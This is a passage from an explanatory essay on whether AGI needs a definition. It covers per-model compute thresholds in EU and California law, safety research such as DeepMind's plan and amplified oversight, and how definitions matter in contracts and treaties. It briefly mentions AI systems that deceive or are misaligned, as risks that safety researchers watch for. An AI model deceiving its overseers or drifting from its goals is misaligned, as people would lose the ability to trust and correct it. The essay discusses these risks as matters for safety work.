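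These laws also apply their thresholds to each model separately. Ten specialised models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations each would all fall below the EU's threshold, even if together they could run a firm. The thresholds can miss learning after release as well. California's law counts computing that a developer uses for later fine-tuning, but an assistant that improves by keeping good notes adds almost nothing to the total.

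### Whether safety work needs a definition of AGI

Many safety researchers could reasonably say that they don't need a definition of AGI. They can look for dangerous abilities, secure a model against theft, watch for deception and train it to respect limits without one. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities support this view. So does DeepMind's plan, which groups risks by cause, such as a malicious user or a misaligned system, and aims for protections that developers can put in place at any time.

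Researchers still have to state which abilities they are preparing for. Amplified oversight is worth the effort if people can't check a system's work, and goal drift matters if the system can learn a lot while in use. But researchers can state these assumptions one by one. Shah and colleagues used a level of AGI as a convenient illustration, and most of their plan would still apply without the term.

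Aguilera Briones, who thinks definitions deserve much more attention, agrees that research on how systems behave can proceed without the label. He is concerned about claims, contracts and regulations that take effect when AGI arrives. Nobody can apply them until someone defines the term, and whoever defines it gains a good deal of power. He would therefore ask who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. For Microsoft and OpenAI, the 2025 panel was a better way to certify AGI than a declaration by OpenAI alone would have been.

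The companies eventually found it easier to use dates, and some treaties could also avoid defining AGI. Two governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI could agree on a computing limit or a list of forbidden abilities. But if they promised to share the benefits of AGI, or to stop before building it, they would need a definition and someone both sides trusted to apply it. Otherwise, either government could claim that its system wasn't AGI because, for example, it still negotiated poorly.
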